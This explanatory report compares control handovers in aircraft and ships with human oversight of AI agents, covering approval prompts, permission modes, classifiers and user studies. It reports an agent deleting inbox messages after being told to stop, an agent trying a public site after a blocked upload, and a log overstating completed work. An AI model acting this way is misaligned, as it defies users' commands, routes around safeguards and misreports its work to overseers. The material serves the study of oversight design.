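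Drivers also have less time to respond. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If it points one degree off course at 120 km/h, it moves sideways at 0.58 metres per second and reaches the line in about 1.5 seconds. The closest comparison in the FAA's autopilot tests is therefore the last part of a landing, where the pilot gets no extra time after recognising a fault.

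## What goes wrong when control passes between stations on ships and remotely flown aircraft?

Ships and remotely flown aircraft often have several control stations, and control can pass between them while the vehicle is moving. If the power lever is set to 80% at the first station and 20% at the second, switching directly to the second lever's setting makes power drop sharply, although nobody has moved either lever. People can also lose track of which station has control, especially if steering and thrust can be transferred to different stations.

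### The Predator B crash near Nogales

On the night of 25 April 2006, a Predator B, a large uncrewed aircraft, was patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection. Its ground station in Arizona had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. One lever had a different function on each console, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007):

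| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel on | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel off, engine stops | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

Camera operators normally left the lever in the middle. When the pilot's console froze, he switched control to the second console without consulting the checklist, which told him to move that console's lever forward first. The transfer cut off the fuel. The pilot told investigators he had been in a hurry, the Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reports.

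The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display did not normally show engine data, because camera operators don't use it. Another display mixed engine warnings with many others in no order of priority, and the same tone sounded for every fault. With the engine stopped, the aircraft also shut down its satellite link to save battery power. The pilot could not tell whether the second console had frozen too. It was still working, and the NTSB thought he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

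Instead, he sent the aircraft onto its lost-link route, a preset path it flies by itself until contact returns. This handed control to automation that could follow the route but could not reopen the fuel valve. The aircraft descended until the ground station lost contact, then crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB's probable cause included the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a required instructor. The pilot had 519 hours on the Predator A, which has no such lever, and 27 on the Predator B. But in 2004 a Coast Guard crew had also cut off the fuel by switching positions on a very similar aircraft, though they restarted the engine. The need to switch consoles was also foreseeable, since the station's logbook recorded nine lockups in the three months before the crash. The design relied on a hurried pilot to remember a step, and the engine stopped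 if he missed it.

### The USS John S. McCain collision

The destroyer USS John S. McCain had touch-screen controls that let the crew assign steering and thrust to different stations. The helm usually handled both, but a neighbouring station, the lee helm, could take over thrust. A station at the back of the ship could take over steering in an emergency.

In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering control passed between them. In backup manual mode, a station could take control without anyone else's consent, so that the crew could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. Miller, Rose and colleagues at ProPublica report that the captain preferred backup mode because the system had issued 63 alerts that month, mostly about steering, and he no longer trusted its automated functions. Neither he nor the Navy clearly understood that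 backup mode removed the safeguard of requiring both stations to act.

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the ship was entering the crowded Singapore Strait. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and control speed at once, and ordered thrust control moved to the lee helm station. A third sailor transferred control of the left propeller shaft, but before he could transfer the right one, steering control also moved to the lee helm. All three sailors denied touching anything that could have transferred it. The NTSB concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control of steering by accident, according to the findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker.

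Each sailor's screen showed which station controlled the steering, but in a small box with green text only a little larger than 12-point type, and neither noticed. The helmsman turned his wheel slightly each way, saw no response and reported a loss of steering. This was a reasonable test, but it would give the same result whether the rudder had failed or the wheel was no longer in control. After so many steering alarms, a failure must have seemed plausible. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official report, found that nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had really failed.

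The helmsman had been holding some right rudder against the current, and without it the ship began to turn left. Uneven thrust then made the turn worse. The two throttles had been "ganged" at the helm, so that moving one moved both, but the transfer separated them. The lee helmsman had to tick a small box to rejoin them. He remembered doing so, but according to the recorded data they stayed separate. When the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. At one point the system was commanding 44 revolutions per minute on the left and 87 on the right.

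| Approximate time | Course | Rate of turn to the left | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:21:00 | 228° | 0.26° per second | Helmsman reports loss of steering |
| 05:22:00 | 216° | 0.2° per second | Captain is about to order 10 knots |
| Before 05:23:00 | 204° | 0.4° per second | Left shaft slows first |
| 05:23:00 | 192° | 0.5° per second | Rear station takes steering |
| 05:23:25 | 183° | 0.54° per second | Helm has taken steering back |
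| 05:23:40 | 177° | Almost none | Right rudder checks the turn |
| 05:23:58 | | | Collision |

The captain remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudder at zero while the ship turned left. Uneven thrust would have explained the turn, but he and his second-in-command were concentrating on the steering.

The helm and the rear station each had a red button that gave steering to the station where it was pressed. The NTSB concluded that pressing the helm's button when the helmsman first reported the problem would probably have prevented the collision. Many of the crew believed that this button sent steering to the rear station. When an officer ordered the rear station to take over, a sailor there pressed its button, but a sailor on the bridge then pressed the helm's button to help, which took steering back to the bridge.

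Control of the destroyer's steering passed between stations three times in less than half a minute. During these changes, the rudder swung 33 degrees to the left. The NTSB called this input inadvertent, while Singapore's investigators attributed it to a steering test at the rear station. The oil tanker Alnic MC then struck the destroyer's left side, killing 10 sailors and injuring 48.

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as poor Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The investigators also found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. These explanations overlap. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* points out that the Navy's manual did not mention the box for ganging the throttles, so better training would have had to cover something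 the manual left out.

### The Royal Majesty's change of navigation source

The data an autopilot relies on can change even when control stays at one station. On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston, with an autopilot that used GPS to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes later, the GPS antenna cable came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's heading and speed, so it does not account for sideways drift. The autopilot did not detect the change and kept following the estimated positions.

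The ship ran aground near Nantucket Island at about 22:25 the next evening, 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it was. The error had built up over roughly 33.5 hours, so the average drift was:

17 / 33.5 ≈ 0.5 knots

At about 14 knots, a sideways drift of that size puts the ship only about two degrees off course. Nobody would see this from the bridge in open sea.

The receiver gave a one-second alarm and then displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant it had no valid satellite position. But the letters were very small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the main console showed no perceptible change, and the installer had not connected a louder external alarm. The officers therefore had little chance of noticing when the receiver switched to dead reckoning.

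They had much better chances later. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, was accurate near the US coast. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) records the chief officer's testimony that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that Loran-C placed the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to reconcile with the grounding, because at a steady drift the ship would have been about 14 miles west of its GPS position by 17:00.

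That evening, the chief officer detected a buoy on radar when and where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but glare kept him from identifying it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a shoal well to the west. Early in the next watch, lookouts reported high red lights, which came from towers on Nantucket. The new watch officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. When lookouts also reported blue and white water ahead, he acknowledged their reports but did nothing. He had also reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, and the NTSB concluded that the 12-mile setting would have shown the island.

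The captain visited the bridge repeatedly to check progress. He compared the plotted positions with the radar's map display, but both relied on the same faulty data, so their agreement could not confirm the ship's position. The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them, and systems that compare independent position receivers and warn of any large difference between them.

### Remedies

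For control transfers, designers have several options, which would have helped in different ways:

| Remedy | Predator B | McCain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse transfer until the levers match | Would have kept the fuel on | Might have blocked the steering transfer | Can delay an emergency takeover |
| Move the new lever to match automatically | Could have kept the fuel on | Could have preserved the right rudder at first | Needs to know the command in force |
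| Require both stations to accept | Little use with one console frozen | Would probably have stopped the steering transfer | Fails if the first station is out of action |
| Show clearly who controls what | Little use, as the pilot knew which console he was using | Would have shown where steering was | Someone has to look |

One change proposed after the Predator B crash would block transfer if the lever positions did not match, but the NTSB could not assess it because the operator and manufacturer had not released the details. Matching the levers by hand was already a checklist item, and the crash shows how easily a pilot can skip it.

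Motors could move the second lever to match the current fuel command, as an autothrottle moves the thrust levers in some airliners. On the Predator B, however, the lever could not follow the fuel command while it was also adjusting the camera. The designers would have needed to give the lever only one function or have it move into place just before the transfer. If the first console froze, the system would also have to get the current command from the aircraft.

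Explicit acceptance resembles the spoken handover between airline pilots, but the equipment can enforce it. The McCain lost this protection when the captain chose the backup mode. An emergency takeover has to work without consent, but it could still trigger an alert at every station and require someone to acknowledge it.

A useful display would have to show who controls each function separately. On the McCain, it would have named the station controlling the rudder and each shaft, and shown whether the throttles were ganged. The Navy has chosen to install physical throttles and simplified touch screens on new destroyers and to refit 32 existing ones. A mismatch between two levers should be easier to notice than one between two sliders on a screen. But physical levers can also be in the wrong position when a station receives control, so they still need some form of matching.

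### Remote operators and signal delay

In a remote operation centre, people on shore supervise ships and sometimes steer them. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes modes that range from passive monitoring to direct control, with a coordinated handover when the operator takes over from the automation. Distance delays the ship's visible response to a command. Until that delay has passed, an operator who tests a control, as the McCain's helmsman did, can't tell whether the control is working, the link is broken, or their station is not in control.

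Delay also makes steering harder. In the tracking model that Gilbert and colleagues used, a controller corrects a gap with gain Kp after a delay τ. The corrections settle down only if:

Kp × τ < π/2

With their gain of 4.3 per second, the total delay must stay below 0.37 seconds. The person's own reaction takes 0.14 seconds, which leaves about 0.23 seconds for the signal. If the signal takes longer, each correction arrives so late that the swings grow. With a signal delay of one second, the operator would have to respond much more gently, cutting the gain to less than a third of its original value.

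*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reported a similar figure from an experiment with a ground robot. Operators' speed and accuracy first fell significantly between delays of 200 and 300 milliseconds. The close match with the model is partly luck, because the model's gain came from a different task. The delay at which a drop becomes significant also depends on the number of participants, apparently ten here, so shorter delays may do some harm.

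*A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation* (2026) tested ways to compensate for delay in steering an underwater vehicle. Operators used a view from the vehicle, vibration cues, or a reconstructed view from outside it. With a half-second delay, the view from the vehicle led to significantly more collisions than either alternative. With a one-second delay, the outside view led to fewer collisions and faster completion than both the others. At that delay, a vibration that warns of a nearby obstacle may come too late to help, while a wider view lets the operator plan ahead. The case for touch cues in a cockpit therefore applies only partly to remote control.

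The operators in both experiments were already steering. A supervisor who takes over from automation also has to work out what is happening, which can take far longer than the signal takes to arrive. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Shyshova and colleagues of highly automated inland vessels, in which takeovers could be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. It also cites evidence that operators do worse when they supervise three vessels. It describes a 2025 prototype control centre by Gusev and colleagues that explicitly shows the mode and who has authority.

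Explanations might help operators understand the situation faster. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) showed four experienced mariners explanations of why a ship's collision-avoidance system had chosen one manoeuvre over another. The study collected their opinions in simulated encounters where the system had every other vessel's exact position, so it did not test whether explanations help people notice when the system's information about its surroundings is wrong. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends certifying remote operators in simulations that include faulty sensors, delayed communications, several vessels and emergency handovers.

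## What can users see when an AI agent shares their software?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it click in a browser, type, run commands or edit files. The user can often change the same pages and files while the agent works. In the studies below, people supervised an agent or a simulation of one, although many of the results come from surveys.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that gives the user something to check at every stage. The prototype first proposes a plan, which the user can edit and must accept. While it works, the user sees a text log beside a live browser, with a preview of upcoming clicks. It asks for approval before actions that may be irreversible and ends with an answer the user can check against the log and screenshots.

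The plan states the agent's goal in words, whereas pilots have to infer an autopilot's goal from its mode and commands. Seven of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI edited the plan to add their own preferences. Developers supervise other agents in similar stages. The 17 interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards.

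### What an approval prompt shows

Most commercial approval prompts show much less than Magentic-UI does. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical prompt is a raw command on a single line.

The text of a software command can be much harder to interpret than a pull on an aircraft's stick, which has a fairly direct effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a set-up script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

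An action can also be harmful only because of earlier steps. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers requests like this, with 20 people using each of four prompts:

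| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when prompts gave more information, but those prompts took longer to read. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain, because the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of those two prompts.

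The statements in this experiment were also always correct. A real system would have to work out the combined effect itself. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89% of violations.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

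In a better test, 1,053 paid professional testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a model that checks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers blocked six of the 116 it missed, so their review would have added little as a second check.

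Anthropic used these results to justify asking users less often, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. But the drop over a session fits the idea that repeated prompts make people less attentive.

Hossain and colleagues' participants did much better than the testers, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt. Half the requests they reviewed were unsafe and reviewing was their whole task, while the testers met one dangerous command in the middle of other work. The participants therefore had more reason to expect trouble, like the pilots in many cockpit experiments.

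Developers who check an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said the same. Developers who had heard of security incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after the researchers controlled for how much each developer used agents.

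Fewer prompts do not necessarily improve decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond the assigned task.

| Who decided | Average prompts | Actions beyond the task that were blocked |
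|---|---|---|
| User approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model handled some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| User set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions when prompted. All three groups felt very much in control.

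Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many users might welcome such a call. The experiment therefore measures how often people let an agent exceed its task, which is not quite the same as how often they miss a mistake.

### Watching and interrupting

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Like pilots, these users seem to discover many problems from what the automation has already done.

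Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study reported by Blockchain News, new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users may interrupt more because they are better at spotting trouble, but users who have turned off the approval prompts also have fewer other ways to stop an action. The figures don't measure how many errors users missed.

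An agent's speed limits how much a supervisor can check by watching. In Mozannar and colleagues' benchmark runs, the agent typically produced an event every five seconds. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds to judge one request with the most informative prompt, enough time for about six more events. An agent that waits for approval avoids this problem, but one that doesn't wait can get several steps ahead of its supervisor.

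Software has no settled equivalent of a control that the user can feel. Magentic-UI's preview of upcoming clicks comes closest, but it helps only users who are looking at it. Many users wanted to leave Magentic-UI running in the background, and one said that watching it all the time "defeats the whole purpose".

Telling an agent to stop is also less reliable than disconnecting an autopilot. Yan describes a safety researcher who had instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A typed instruction works only if the agent follows it, so users need a pause control that works whatever the agent does.

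### Checking finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find faults after an agent has finished. Thirty-six people used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. For example, one billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

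Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. They had rarely relied on the automatic checks alone, but many of their own tests could not have revealed the fault. Rerunning the supplied billing example proved little, while testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the error. In five cases, participants produced the evidence they needed but misread it.

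Participants' results improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. A visible failure may also have made them more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

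Checking a log has similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the same Magentic-UI sessions as the 2025 study. When participants used Magentic-UI to compare aquarium ticket prices, ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong total. In six, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed. Current agents may make fewer such errors, but that does not make the remaining errors easier to spot.

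In another session, the agent had added three items to a food order, according to the log. The participant believed this, but the order in the browser contained only two. The log was not enough to confirm the result, just as a thrust lever's movement is not enough to confirm that the engine has responded.

The researchers then tried other displays. A checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions seemed promising in a small trial, so they built it into a new interface and tested it with 12 more people. These participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed (77%, compared with 73% with the standard log). When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of seven, up from 3.6. The rows of green ticks may have reassured them about wrong answers.

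### When both make changes

If the user starts working in the browser, Magentic-UI's agent immediately hands over control, and a message shows that the user is in control. Unlike aircraft controls, Magentic-UI doesn't add or average the two parties' inputs, and most software actions, such as deleting a file, couldn't be sensibly averaged.

Conflicts can still arise after the handover. Suppose an agent reads a document, the user corrects a line, and the agent then saves a version based on what it read earlier. The correction disappears, even though the user and the agent never acted at the same time. The user would feel no resistance and might not notice until much later.

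The agent also needs information about what the user has done. Magentic-UI prompts users to report any changes they made while in control. Like a spoken handover between pilots, this depends on someone remembering. Three participants complained that the agent did not account for their changes to the plan. Neither Magentic-UI study counted how often users and agents undid each other's work, so there is little evidence on how common or serious such conflicts are.

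Software has an advantage over an aircraft because users can undo many actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and reversible deletions. These give a supervisor who notices a mistake late another chance to correct it, but they do not help once the agent has sent an email.

After a user rejects an action, the agent may still look for another way to proceed, as Claude Code usually does when its classifier blocks an action. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or ruling out a whole approach.

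### Which permission mode is on?

A permission mode determines which actions an agent can take without asking the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Users can instead approve actions themselves or bypass the checks. They can also write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and about half of active command-line users had done so by June 2026.

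If a command runs without a prompt, the user could be in any of these situations:

| Setting | What checked the command |
|---|---|
| Manual approval, with a rule that allows it | The user's earlier rule |
| Auto mode | The classifier |
| Permission checks bypassed | Nothing |

The user sees no prompt in any of the three cases, so its absence doesn't show which one applies, much as the cruise control Degani described gave no sign of whether it was engaged. A user who remembers the old default may also take the lack of prompts to mean that the agent has done nothing that needs permission.

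Auto mode suspends very broad permission rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. If someone switches from auto mode to manual approval expecting tighter control, Python commands could therefore run without a prompt or a classifier check.

Claude Code can also change its permission handling without a command from the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This change should be easier to notice because prompts start to appear.

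Anthropic's announcement explains how to switch modes but reports no test of whether users know which mode is on. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, some of whom were unsure how tools like Claude Code decide when to ask permission. In their later survey of 115 practitioners, 73% said they fully understood what agents do, but that was their own assessment. Researchers could test users' understanding directly by changing the mode during a session and asking them what would happen to the next command.

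### Several agents at once

A pilot usually supervises one aircraft, but a user can run several agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions open and checks them when needed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

Magentic-UI marks a session with a red dot only when the system needs input, so the dot cannot reveal an error that the agent has not detected. Most participants understood the dot, but some struggled to work out what had happened while they were away. Agents may also delegate work to sub-agents, and one person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said the sub-agents' instructions and actions were impossible to follow.
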